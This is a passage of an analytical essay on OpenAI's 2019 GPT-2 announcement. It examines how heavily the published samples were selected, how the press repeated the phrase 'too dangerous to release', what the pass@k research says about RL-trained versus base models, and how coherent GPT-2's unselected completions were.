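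Some critics didn't dispute GPT-2's ability either. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that academic language researchers had reacted mostly negatively. Two of their complaints were that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except publicity. Both complaints could be true even if GPT-2 wrote everything OpenAI said it did.

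The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended withholding GPT-2 on a different ground, arguing that false news had never needed to be convincing or consistent and only had to repeat roughly what the headline said. This is a reasonable point about false news, but it weakens the case for a selected sample. If incoherent text is good enough for false news, a propagandist doesn't need to pick the best of ten completions, and a typical one would have been better evidence of the danger.

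The argument from misuse also depends on people using the ability soon, which no sample can show. Clark returned to the problem of timing in an essay quoted in *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024), where he compared AI forecasts to financial trading, in which someone can be right about what will happen and still have little chance of getting the timing right. Another passage, reprinted in *gpt2 five years on*, warns against designing policies for one specific future based on a very confident model of the risk.

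### Pass@k, the modern form of the argument

Researchers now have a standard measure for ability in this sense. It is called pass@k, and it is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. They first used it for computer code, and *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) describes it as a widely established measure of a model's potential for reasoning. An estimate from exactly k attempts would be noisy, so researchers generate a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and compute

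pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, and the fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n are all failures. If exactly one of OpenAI's ten unicorn stories were good, pass@1 would be 10%, pass@5 would be 50% and pass@10 would be 100%. For the same ten stories, a critic of the sample would quote the 10% figure and a defender would quote the 100% figure.

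The best-known study of the gap between such figures is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The study covers reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and the training makes attempts that end in a correct answer more likely. This training greatly improves scores in mathematics and programming. Yue and colleagues investigated whether it teaches models to solve new problems or only makes them more reliable on problems they could already solve occasionally.

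They compared models before and after the training, testing them on mathematics, code and problems with images, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. In one experiment they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with about 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 hard mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Unseen problems, pass@1 | Unseen problems, pass@256 |
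|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 steps | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 steps | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The trained model was far better with one attempt, but the base model overtook it with 256, and more training widened the gap. The base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, an American school competition, at least once. A trained version solved 19 at least once, all of which the base model also solved.

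For example, suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time, and training raises the first to 90% and lowers the second to zero. The average success rate on one attempt rises from 2% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model can solve only the first.

Yue and colleagues concluded that this training brings out abilities the base model already has and adds no fundamentally new ones. But with one of the six training algorithms they tried, Reinforce++, the trained model did slightly better than the base model at 256 attempts on all three sets of problems in the comparison.

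GPT-2 was also a base model, and the study supports the defenders of its samples on one important point. A base model's average output can greatly understate what the model is able to do. Qwen2.5-7B solved a tenth of the problems with one attempt at each, but could solve about two thirds given more attempts.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A model that makes hundreds of attempts can also reach the right answer by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore checked the reasoning behind the rarest successes by hand. Of 25 school-level problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time, 24 had at least one solution with correct reasoning. The same was true of five of six AIME problems, with one unclear case left out.

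They also printed two of the base model's AIME solutions as examples of correct reasoning, "manually selected from 2048 samplings". This is much heavier selection than OpenAI's, yet one of the chosen solutions contains errors. The problem asks how many residents of a town own all four of certain items, and the model gets the right answer, 73, but makes two arithmetic mistakes that cancel out. It adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905.

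Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, objected mainly that a model can reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. They counted an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer were right. There were too many solutions to read by hand, so they had another language model check each one several times. By this count, the trained model beat the base model on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every number of attempts per problem (k) up to 1,024. It had no clear lead on two easier sets, where the base model needed only a few tries, and no lead on a set with many physics problems. The result also depends on the checking model, which sometimes gave different verdicts on the same solution.

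Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, likewise argued that when a model gets many attempts at a problem with a numerical answer, its success partly reflects the number of attempts. They proposed counting a problem as solved only if the model answers correctly in at least a set share of its attempts. If that share were one half and the same standard applied to stories, a model that wrote one good story in ten would get no credit, however many it wrote.

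Other replies found that the answer depends on the task. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), training did widen the range of logic puzzles that models could solve, and on AIME the larger base model never caught up with its trained version. The same paper warns that pass@k changes with the sampling settings. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) let a model search for documents. On 100 questions that needed two searches, the second building on the first, the trained model solved 81 within 64 attempts, only four more than the base model. On mathematics without searching, the two models tied at 84.

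Most later papers describe both gains and losses. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but the model stopped solving other problems, and these losses increasingly offset the gains. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) accepts that training can destroy abilities the base model had, and proposes a way to protect them. In November 2026, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* reached a conclusion close to that of Yue and colleagues. It found that training changes which outputs a model produces but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally.

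People can still disagree about whether a success that turns up once in a thousand attempts is an ability. Yue and colleagues concede that, given an astronomically large number of attempts, even drawing tokens at random would produce a correct solution. The unicorn story is stronger evidence of an ability, because a real user might make ten tries.

### A story needs someone to choose it

The comparison with mathematics is weakest when it comes to recognizing a success. A program can instantly compare 1,024 answers with the correct one, and it can run code against a set of tests. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) notes that the kind of training Yue and colleagues studied is limited to tasks with such a check. No program in 2019 could pick the best of ten unicorn stories, so a person had to read them.

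Reading ten samples to pick the best takes about a quarter of an hour, since the published completion has roughly 350 words and ten like it come to about 3,500. A forger who wants one good article may well accept that, because writing it would probably take longer. Someone who wants ten thousand articles can't read ten versions of each, and has to publish whatever the model produces. The best of ten is therefore good evidence about careful forgery on a small scale but poor evidence about automated spam, although OpenAI listed both among its worries.

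A mathematics problem also comes with a standard of success, but whoever picked the unicorn story had to choose one. If a story only has to be fluent, keep to its subject and read like a news report, at least one of the ten tries succeeded. If its facts must also agree with one another, much as Wen and colleagues required the reasoning to be right, the four-horned unicorns are enough to make the published story fail. One of the nine unpublished stories might have met this stricter standard.

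## The case that the samples misled the public

OpenAI said in its post that the unicorn story had taken ten tries, but many more people probably heard about GPT-2 from the news. News writers shortened the samples and usually left out the number of tries, and their articles often ran under headlines about danger. In 2019, critics argued that this gave the public an inflated idea of the model. Some objected to the selected samples and others to OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-2, and a person could make either objection without the other.

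### What the news outlets printed

OpenAI emailed information in advance to selected journalists who agreed not to publish before a set time, according to The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator?* (2019). OpenAI also let several outlets try the full model. Other outlets had little information beyond the post and its eight samples.

The Independent based its article on the post. Cockburn (2019), in *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*, printed the unicorn prompt and the first three paragraphs of the completion, and told readers that the software "reportedly took 10 attempts to produce this coherent example". But Cockburn didn't mention the contradiction over the number of horns or the puzzling reference to two centuries, both of which appear in the excerpt. The story's other contradictions come later in the completion, after the excerpt ends.

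Futurism, a technology news site, also led with the unicorns. In *Scientists have made an AI that they think is too dangerous to release*, Robitzski admitted "occasional glitches and incoherent sentences" in the story but identified none, and he did not mention that it took ten tries. He thought OpenAI's examples were so well written that a reader would struggle to tell whether a human had written them. He also reported that, by OpenAI's own admission, GPT-2 worked only about half the time. OpenAI had said that about 50% of samples were reasonable on subjects common in the training data, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, which did not include talking unicorns.

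Journalists who had tried the model, or had OpenAI run a prompt for them, could show output other than the eight samples. At The Guardian, Hern (2019), in *New AI fake text generator may be too dangerous to release*, used the newspaper's own prompts and wrote that GPT-2 "rarely shows" the quirks of older systems. At The Verge, Vincent (2019), in *OpenAI's New Multitalented AI Writes, Translates, and Slanders*, was much less impressed by the writing, which he found "usually easily identifiable as non-human" because it strayed off topic and lacked overall coherence. He was more impressed by the range of things one model could do.

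MIT Technology Review's *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news* (Knight, 2019) opened with a fake story that GPT-2 had written from the first few words, in which Russia declares war on the United States after Donald Trump accidentally fires a missile. The article called this a troubling example of how well AI could fool people, but added that much of the time the model produced "superficially coherent gibberish" or text that looked copied from news sites. The BBC's *Researchers create 'malicious' writing AI* (Lee, 2019) printed a completion that OpenAI had generated from a BBC prompt, with Lee's comments in square brackets. In another demonstration for the BBC, GPT-2 named the organizer of a protest march as "Paddy Power", a chain of betting shops.

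The table also includes The Next Web's *OpenAI's new language bot is scary good at predicting text* (2019), which singled out OpenAI's essay against recycling.

| Report | Text it featured | Number of tries | Errors it mentioned | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cockburn, The Independent | Opening of the unicorn story | 10 | None in the story | "too dangerous to release, say creators" |
| Robitzski, Futurism | Opening of the unicorn story | Not given | "Occasional glitches", none identified | "an AI that they think is too dangerous to release" |
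| The Next Web | Recycling essay | Not given | Repetition, "losing the plot" | "scary good", "perhaps too good" |
| Hern, The Guardian | Completions of its own prompts | Not given | Few; older systems' quirks rare | "may be too dangerous to release, say creators" |
| Vincent, The Verge | Several completions, some from its own tests | Not given | Strays off topic, lacks coherence | "Writes, Translates, and Slanders" |
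| Knight, MIT Technology Review | Its own prompt about war with Russia | Not given | Often "gibberish" | "risks mass-producing fake news" |
| Lee, BBC | OpenAI's completion of a BBC prompt | Not given | Yes, inside the text | "'malicious' writing AI" |

Vincent, Knight and Lee had all seen completions that OpenAI did not choose for its post, and they were the most specific about what went wrong. Hern had also seen such completions but was less specific. This is only a rough pattern across seven reports, but it suggests that spending some time with the model was a good way to correct the impression the samples gave.

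Journalists with access to GPT-2 could still select their samples, though. A journalist who wants a striking example has the same reason as OpenAI to rerun a prompt. OpenAI at least reported how many tries it took, whereas Knight did not say how many he needed to get the Russian declaration of war, and Hern gave no count either. Wired prompted the model with "Hillary Clinton and George Soros" and got a political conspiracy theory, which Robitzski then repeated as evidence of the danger.

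A reprint could also omit a label that would have made GPT-2 look better. The Next Web's article about the exaggerated coverage reprinted the whole report of the stolen nuclear material, with OpenAI's headings for the human and machine parts, but left out the words "first try".

### The essay against recycling

David Luan, OpenAI's vice president of engineering, told Vincent that the team had wanted to see GPT-2 argue for something they found counterintuitive, and had settled on why recycling is bad for the world. Luan called the essay it produced "really competent, really well-reasoned" and said it would have earned a good score on the SAT, the American college entrance test. Vincent opened his article with this story, then reported that Luan and his colleagues considered the essay a bit of a fluke. He quoted Dario Amodei, the research director, as saying "that only happens a small fraction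 of the time".

The eight samples in the post include a tirade against recycling, which OpenAI labeled "25 tries". This is probably the essay Luan meant, because the subject and position are the same, and one success in 25 is 4%, which fits Amodei's "small fraction". But Vincent never quotes the essay in his prose, and Luan could have meant one of at least 24 other attempts OpenAI made at the same prompt.

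If the two essays are the same text, readers of The Verge learned that the essay was unusually good but not that it had taken 25 tries. That number is a bit more informative than "small fraction". Suppose OpenAI stopped at the first acceptable completion, after 24 failures. If GPT-2 could write an acceptable essay on this prompt more than about 12% of the time, 24 straight failures would have had less than a 5% chance.

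The sample that OpenAI published doesn't live up to Luan's description. It begins well enough, with a claim that recycling is bad for the environment, for health and for the economy. Then it blames recycling for obesity, heart disease and cancer without giving a reason. It also calls for people to "get back to basics and get back to basics in our recycling efforts", which contradicts its claim that recycling destroys the earth. One sentence about making paper contains the phrase "packaging materials" four times.

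The argument also fails halfway through, where the essay's evidence becomes that making a paper product creates tons of waste at every step. That is an objection to making new paper and, if anything, a reason to recycle old paper. The last sentence gives "to keep the recycling process running efficiently" as a goal, so the essay ends up supporting the recycling it began by opposing.

The Next Web asked its readers to overlook the essay's repeated sentences and look towards the end, where GPT-2 brings up the waste from manufacturing. Its writer called this "smart stuff", although the essay stops supporting its own thesis in that passage. If Luan, the OpenAI engineer, was talking about the same text, he and the journalist both seem to have mistaken the vocabulary of an argument for an argument. This matters more to the critics' case than the missing number, because even a reader who knew about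 the 25 tries might have assumed that the one success was a good essay.

### Where "too dangerous to release" came from

The phrase most people remember, "too dangerous to release", does not appear in OpenAI's announcement of 14 February. OpenAI said it was withholding the model because of "our concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It called the decision an experiment and added that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It expected other researchers to be able to reproduce the work, and hoped to give the field more time to discuss the consequences before they did.

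The earliest clearly dated use of the phrase is The Guardian's headline of the same day, which said that the generator "may be too dangerous to release, say creators". Newspaper editors usually write the headlines, so the words may not be Hern's. Wired used a close variant, "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public". Because of the embargo, several editors were writing about the same material at the same time, and two of them could easily have chosen the same words. Nothing in the coverage shows that they got the phrase from OpenAI. The passage The Next Web quoted from OpenAI's email matches the wording of the post.

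The Guardian's version travelled fast and lost its "may be" on the way. Slashdot's *New AI Fake Text Generator May Be Too Dangerous To Release* passed it on to programmers unchanged. On 15 February, Nieman Lab's *A new AI fake-news generator may be "too dangerous to release"* (2019) put quotation marks around the phrase, which makes it look like something OpenAI had said. The Independent dropped the "may be" the same day and kept "say creators". TechRadar cited The Guardian for some of its facts and told readers that the system had been "deemed too dangerous to release". (It also described the training data as roughly 10 million news articles, when OpenAI had used about 8 million web pages of all kinds.)

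Some sites added the phrase "too dangerous" even when they reposted careful articles. One blog republished Knight's piece as "The brilliant language AI too dangerous to release", and a site for information professionals put "This AI Fake Text May Be Too Dangerous" above Lee's. Neither reporter's original headline contained the word "dangerous".

In February 2019, The Verge wrote only that OpenAI was "treading cautiously". When OpenAI released the full model that November, The Verge's headline attributed a stronger claim to the company, calling GPT-2 the text generator that OpenAI "Said Was Too Dangerous To Share". Slashdot reprinted the headline.

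The phrase is a defensible paraphrase. OpenAI did refuse to release GPT-2 because people might misuse it. Its staff had also made statements to reporters that supported a stronger version. Jack Clark, the policy director, told Knight that the team had "quickly discovered it's possible to generate malicious-esque content quite easily", and Luan told Wired that someone with malicious intent could generate high-quality fake news.

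The headlines left out how unsure OpenAI was, and about which model. Clark also told Knight that the technology might be used for propaganda if it matured, which he thought would take one or two years. According to The Next Web, OpenAI said on the record that it wasn't sure this particular model was safe, but that it hadn't meant journalists to think it knew the model was dangerous.

Miles Brundage, a research scientist at OpenAI who worked on policy, gave a similar answer in a follow-up article by Vincent (2019) later that month. He asked people to distinguish what OpenAI had said from what others said. He added that OpenAI had tried to describe both GPT-2's current abilities and the risks of a broader class of systems, and that "we should have been more precise on that distinction". The admission is fair, because the post moves straight from eight GPT-2 samples to the "policy implications"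 of large language models, and a reader in a hurry would naturally assume that the samples showed the danger.

### The complaint about the samples

Few of the critics objected to the selection itself. The most direct was Hugh Zhang, an editor at the online magazine The Gradient and a researcher at Stanford. In his article there, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), he pointed out that OpenAI had picked the unicorn prompt as well as the completion. Sentences that would normally count as nonsense may seem to fit when the prompt is nonsense too, so readers can miss faults in a story about talking unicorns that they would notice in one about a city council.

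In the first two paragraphs alone, Zhang found the two faults that Cockburn had printed without comment, the number of horns and the two centuries. He anticipated the objection that this was nitpicking, and answered that software had been able to produce grammatical but meaningless text for decades. One program writes postmodernist essays from a set of grammar rules, and another, Mathgen, does the same for mathematics papers. A reader who doesn't know the field can't tell their output from the real thing. Grammatical sentences are therefore weak evidence of understanding, and Zhang took the contradictions as a sign that GPT-2 had none. He also judged that nobody could directly misuse any of OpenAI's samples.

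Zhang then corrected part of his article, because Alec Radford, the GPT-2 paper's first author, told him that he had linked to the wrong page of unselected samples. After reading the right page, Zhang wrote that the raw samples were "much closer to the cherry-picked stories". This was OpenAI's best reply to the complaint about selection, and it came from a critic's own reading. Zhang found the same lack of coherence in the raw samples, so his other criticism still applied. If he is right, OpenAI's choice of completion exaggerated GPT-2 less than people supposed, and readers' main mistake was to overrate the chosen texts.

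Nine months later, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell wrote about the model in *Can a Computer Ever Learn to Talk?* (Mitchell, 2019). She called one of the "too dangerous" headlines "overwrought" and the samples "admittedly cherry-picked", but she also found them "alarmingly convincing". She then tried the second-largest model herself. When she gave it the false statement that vaccines have been shown to cause autism, it produced an articulate passage with links to two scientific papers. Both papers exist, but neither has anything to do with vaccines or autism.

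Mitchell told her readers that she needed several runs to get a passage that sounded coherent and human. The one she kept contradicts itself, claiming first that vaccines cause autism and then that they "may not cause autism". Another run produced the claim that boiling water turns into iced water. But a false story can frighten a parent even if it contradicts itself, and Mitchell began to understand OpenAI's hesitation.

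Mitchell was more skeptical about what the samples implied about understanding. GPT-2's 71% on the Winograd Schema Challenge had suggested some common sense, but she described later work at the Allen Institute for AI, which found that some of the test's sentences contain clues to the answer. For example, the word "predators" appears near "lions" more often than near "zebras", so a program can guess who the predators are without knowing anything about either animal. On a new set of sentences without such clues, GPT-2 scored 51%, about the same as guessing at random. This makes the first score much weaker evidence that GPT-2 had learned how the world works.

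Apart from the labels and the footnote in its post, OpenAI's defense was that it had warned the press. Brundage told Vincent, "We know the model sometimes breaks, and we told journalists this". The lab had hoped that reporters who used the model would point out where it broke, and he said this did happen, "but perhaps not to the same extent we imagined".

The coverage partly supports him. Reporters with access did describe failures, and Lee marked them in the text. But the plan depended on those reporters, and it didn't help the many outlets that worked from the post or from each other's stories. Matt Gardner, a language researcher quoted by The Next Web, complained that journalists had seen the large model before publication but no researcher he knew of had. Researchers who work on text generation would have known which prompts to try and how many runs to ask for.

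### The complaint about withholding the model

Most of the anger in February 2019 was about something other than misleading samples. Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher, wrote the best-known attack without accusing OpenAI of misleading anyone with its samples. In *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues* (Lipton, 2019), he accepted that they seemed to stay coherent for longer than earlier results. He thought the work was good, and "interesting but not surprising".

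Lipton shared the worry about fake text. In 2015 he had trained neural networks to fabricate product reviews in the style of particular reviewers, and he had considered the risk real ever since. But the decision to withhold the model puzzled him. He thought withholding a model only helps if others can't build it, and he expected any of dozens of equally strong groups to get similar results within a month or two. One reader replied that OpenAI had acknowledged this and only wanted to buy time for a discussion. Lipton answered that a serious discussion of misuse needs a serious account of the threats, and that a publicity stunt is the wrong way to start that discussion.

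Replication took somewhat longer than Lipton had forecast. Mitchell reported that two graduate students at Brown University published a replication of the full model in August 2019, which they had trained with research credits on Google's cloud service. OpenAI's refusal to release its model therefore delayed public access to such a model by only about six months.

Lipton also blamed the press. He argued that people who follow AI will click on any story about it, and that reporters under pressure to write more find the blogs of famous laboratories just reliable enough to use. This gives those who run these blogs great power over what the public hears. In a comment under his post, a reader who directed a center for health communication and had published on machine learning decades earlier admitted he had fallen for the hype "to a certain extent". But he also thought Lipton had lost perspective,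 because someone who had not kept up with the field would rightly find long passages of connected text astonishing.

That exchange is almost the only direct evidence in the 2019 debate of what a reader took away from the announcement. The Next Web thought the general public probably still believed the text generator was too dangerous to release, and Anima Anandkumar, then at Caltech and the chip company Nvidia, told Vincent that the attention was unhealthy for the public. Both may well have been right, given the headlines, but they had not asked the public and were inferring what people believed from what they had been shown.

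Anandkumar was the harshest of the well-known critics. She called the decision "Malicious BS" on Twitter and accused OpenAI of using the danger as clickbait. She also argued, more carefully, that the policy would stop the people who were least likely to do harm. Most university researchers couldn't afford to rebuild GPT-2, so they could neither check the work nor develop countermeasures, whereas a state that wanted to spread propaganda could easily pay for it.

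Delip Rao, who had worked on detecting fake news, thought the threat itself was exaggerated. He said that people who produce false stories mostly copy and paste from other stories, and that better prose wouldn't get a spammer far because most spam filters also look at signals such as the sender's IP address. He thought OpenAI had not spent enough time showing that the model was dangerous, and that it had primed the press with its own version of events. Richard Socher of the software company Salesforce told Knight, "You don't need AI to create fake news". Benjamin Recht of Berkeley told Lee that OpenAI had a lot of money and produced "a lot of parlour tricks", though he thought it very important for researchers to consider the consequences of their work.

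If Rao and Socher are right, the danger hardly depended on how good the unicorn story was or on the ten tries it took. OpenAI had used the samples to argue that the risk was serious, but these critics could reject that conclusion without finding any fault in the samples.

OpenAI answered that it could release the model later, but that a full release would be, in Brundage's word, "irreversible." He told Vincent that the lab wanted to err on the side of caution. He said it had consulted outside experts on the risks and was considering inviting more people to test the model, to make up for the limited access. In a panel discussion that VentureBeat reported on, Brundage and his colleague Amanda Askell said they weren't highly confident that people would use GPT-2 for more good than harm. Anandkumar, on the same panel, called OpenAI's approach counterproductive.

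The argument that a release can't be undone is sound, but it applies to any model about which a laboratory is unsure, and it doesn't explain why GPT-2 needed so much publicity. Withholding the model also strengthened the complaint about samples. Selected texts do little harm when anyone can run the model and see what it usually writes, but the public had only the texts that OpenAI and reporters had picked.

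### Judgments from 2025 and 2026

OpenAI has since moved closer to its critics. In a March 2025 statement of its views on safety, it described its treatment of GPT-2 as an example of outsized caution. It linked this caution to an older belief that artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do any task a human can, would arrive in one sudden jump. Fortune (2025) reported that Brundage, who had left the company by then, publicly denied that any of the caution had come from expecting such a jump. He recalled that OpenAI had released the model step by step and that many security experts had thanked it for its caution. He feared that OpenAI was now setting a standard that required overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before anyone acted on a concern.

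The phrase "too dangerous to release" came back in April 2026, when Anthropic, a rival laboratory founded by former OpenAI employees, kept its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Journalists cited GPT-2 as a precedent. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* says OpenAI declared GPT-2 "too dangerous to release", in quotation marks, and Mint's *How dangerous is Mythos, Anthropic's new AI model?* says much the same without them. The Indian Express' *Mythos shock* attributes the quotation to Amodei personally, who was running Anthropic by 2026, but in Vincent's report from the day OpenAI announced GPT-2, Amodei was the one who played down the recycling essay.

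The Decoder considered the two cases very different, since Anthropic could point to thousands of vulnerabilities that Mythos had found. Romero (2026), in *What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing*, drew the same contrast. He thought OpenAI withheld GPT-2 out of "caution born out of ignorance", because it didn't know what the model could do, while Anthropic knew exactly what Mythos could do. He couldn't tell whether the GPT-2 decision had been a marketing gimmick, but he leaned towards thinking the worry was genuine. His contrast fits the samples well, because eight texts could show that GPT-2 sometimes wrote fluently, whereas other people can check a security flaw.

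John Thickstun, a researcher who remembered being annoyed by the 2019 announcement, was less forgiving. In The Guardian's *Be skeptical of OpenAI's rogue hacker agent story* (2026), he wrote that someone like him couldn't learn much about the model without access to it. He saw the start of a pattern in which OpenAI proclaims that its AI is dangerous and investors take this to mean that it is powerful, and he noted that Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, five months after the announcement. The timing fits his theory, but it would also fit if Microsoft had been impressed by GPT-2's test results or by OpenAI's staff. Thickstun offers no evidence about what persuaded the company.

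These later writers argue about the decision and hardly mention the samples. An exception appeared on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, the day after the Mythos announcement. The user surprisetalk (2026) had posted a 2019 Slate article that asked when a technology is too dangerous to release, but replaced the question with the title *OpenAI says its new model GPT-2 is too dangerous to release*. Most of the jokes in the thread were at OpenAI's expense, but one commenter remembered how amazing the unicorn story had been to read.

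## How coherent GPT-2 was without selection

OpenAI never published how often GPT-2 wrote something as good as the unicorn story, so defenders and critics of the samples were arguing without this important figure. The numbers of tries allow a rough estimate of that rate. OpenAI also released a lot of unselected text, and researchers at Stanford and the University of Washington later measured the quality of GPT-2 models' writing.

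### What "10 tries" implies

OpenAI made 70 tries to get its eight samples, so it published about 11% of the completions. The Legolas battle took one try and the essay against recycling took 25, so that average is a poor guide to any one sample, and it makes more sense to consider the unicorn story on its own.

Suppose that OpenAI generated unicorn stories one at a time and stopped at the first acceptable one. If every story has the same probability p of being acceptable, the chance of nine failures followed by a success is

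(1 − p)^9 × p

This is highest when p is 1/10, so the best estimate of the success rate is 10%. But ten tries are few, and very different rates could have led to the same result. A 95% interval leaves out the rates that would make the result too surprising in either direction:

- If GPT-2 was good at unicorn stories, OpenAI would rarely have needed ten tries or more. The chance of that is (1 − p)^9, which falls to 2.5% when p = 1 − 0.025^(1/9), or about 34%.
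- If GPT-2 was bad at them, OpenAI would rarely have succeeded within ten tries. The chance of that is 1 − (1 − p)^10, which falls to 2.5% when p = 1 − 0.975^(1/10), or about 0.3%.

The interval therefore runs from about 0.3% to 34%. A user would need about 400 tries on average to get an acceptable story at the low end, and about three at the high end.

If OpenAI generated ten stories and chose the best, that story would rank, on average, at about the 91st percentile of all the stories GPT-2 could write for this prompt. Ten random picks divide the full ranking into eleven stretches that are equally long on average, and only one stretch lies above the best pick, which puts it on average 10/11 of the way from worst to best. This percentile doesn't show how many stories were acceptable, because it would be the same whether GPT-2 wrote well every time or wrote only gibberish.

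The numbers on OpenAI's labels make the second procedure more likely. Apart from the first and second tries, they are 5, 10, 25 and 25. If OpenAI had stopped at the first acceptable text each time, only about one count in five would be a multiple of five, and all four would be multiples of five about once in 625 cases. OpenAI probably either generated completions in batches or rounded its counts. The technical paper's caption for the unicorn story also suggests a batch.

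The table shows both calculations for the eight samples. A "first try" or "second try" was presumably not picked as the best of a batch, so the last column is blank for those rows.

| Tries | Samples | Success rate, if OpenAI stopped at the first acceptable text | 95% interval | Expected percentile, if OpenAI chose the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nuclear theft, GPT-2 announcement, Legolas battle | 100% | 2.5% to 100% | – |
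| 2 | Miley Cyrus | 50% | 1.3% to 97.5% | – |
| 5 | Civil War essay | 20% | 0.5% to 60% | 83rd |
| 10 | Unicorns | 10% | 0.3% to 34% | 91st |
| 25 | Kennedy speech, recycling essay | 4% | 0.1% to 14% | 96th |

All of these success rates are probably too high for new prompts, since OpenAI also chose which prompts to show. Under either procedure, a user with the full model would have needed roughly ten runs to match the story OpenAI printed. If the story was the best of ten, for example, about one completion in eleven should be at least as good. This estimate doesn't show how good the other nine runs were.

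### "About 50% of the time"

OpenAI gave one success rate in its announcement. It said GPT-2 produced "reasonable" samples 50% of the time on subjects that were common in the training data, such as Brexit, Miley Cyrus and *The Lord of the Rings*.

Two of the eight samples are on those subjects, and they took three tries in total. That is consistent with a rate of 50%, but three tries are too few to rule out a much lower one. At a rate of 20%, results at least this good would still occur about 7% of the time.

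If OpenAI stopped at the first acceptable unicorn story, GPT-2 is very unlikely to have had a 50% success rate on unicorns, because the chance of nine failures in a row at that rate is one in 512. This is consistent with OpenAI's claim, since it had said that unfamiliar subjects take more tries. If OpenAI instead chose the best of ten stories, half or even all of them could have been reasonable.

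A bigger problem is that OpenAI did not define "reasonable" or say who judged the texts and how many they judged. The standard can't have been very strict, since the story OpenAI put first describes unicorns with four horns. The 50% is best read as an informal impression of how often a text seemed coherent on a quick reading.

### Eleven completions that nobody picked

The technical paper has better evidence of how coherent GPT-2 was without selection. Radford and colleagues took random pages that the model had not seen in training, gave it the opening of each, and printed what it wrote next. For five of the pages, they gave both the full model and the smallest one 768 tokens and printed a 256-token completion from each. For a sixth, a recipe for mint chocolate cake, they gave the full model 384 tokens and printed six 128-token completions. They used top-k sampling with k set to 40, as for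 the unicorn story.

These conditions were easier in one way, because the model was given several hundred words of human writing to set the subject and style, compared with 36 in the unicorn prompt.

One page was about the history of Spain. Its opening described mosques and palaces from the period of Muslim rule and ended with a heading about the Reconquista, the long Christian conquest of Muslim Spain. The full model continued it in an encyclopedic tone.

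| What GPT-2 wrote | What is known |
|---|---|
| "Reconquista" literally means "The return to the country" | It means "reconquest" |
| In 1092 and 1095 the Reconquista created a united kingdom of Castile and Aragon with a Muslim dynasty | Both kingdoms were Christian, and their heirs married in 1469 |
| Ferdinand IX won the Battle of Poitiers in March 1189 | Spain had no Ferdinand IX, and the famous battles of Poitiers, in France, took place in 732 and 1356 |
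| Saladin's conquest of Jerusalem in 1187 helped to drive the Muslims out of Spain | The date is right, but Saladin was a Muslim ruler who took the city from Christians |
| The Moors retreated north | They retreated south, towards Granada |
| Granada was the last Muslim state in Spain, and the Reconquista ended in 1492 | Both statements are correct |

A reader needs to know some history to catch most of these errors, but others are contradictions within the passage. The Muslims leave the peninsula in the 1180s but still have a state there three centuries later, and the Reconquista ends and is then said to have "resumed". The correct names and dates make the passage more convincing than it should be. A prompt about talking unicorns can't expose historical errors of this kind.

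The smallest model did far worse with the same page. It put the Spanish Empire in the ninth century BC, had the Danube flow from Gibraltar into the south of Spain, and invented a King Alfred II of Sweden. The full model, which had more than ten times as many parameters, kept to roughly the right countries and centuries but still made up the events.

The six cake completions show how much the text varies from one try to the next. They continue a recipe whose author had just explained that bakers without 7-inch pans could make three shorter 8-inch layers instead. All six sound like a baking blog, and two begin new recipes with ingredient lists. One is for a glazed chocolate buttermilk cake, but the ingredients listed for the cake itself include no chocolate, buttermilk or flour. The other is for meringue cookies made with butter, cream, flour and an egg yolk, although meringue is made from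 egg whites.

The other four are advice or stories. One describes the cake as "beautifully moist" and, in the next sentence, as having very little air or moisture. Another recommends whipping egg whites by heating the cake dish over simmering water. In a third, the baker cuts four 7-inch cakes from an 8-inch tart pan and stacks them before baking them. The last introduces two rules about cookie crumbs and chocolate chips, but gives one about raw sugar instead, then moves on to a greeting card with kittens before it breaks off.

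All six GPT-2 completions sounded like a baking blog, but a cook could not have followed any of them, and even the ingredient lists would not have helped. Six completions is a small sample. A model that wrote usable recipes 39% of the time would still fail six times in a row in about one case out of twenty. Still, GPT-2's score changes from six out of six to zero depending on the standard, which is a good reason to distrust any success rate reported without one, including OpenAI's 50%.

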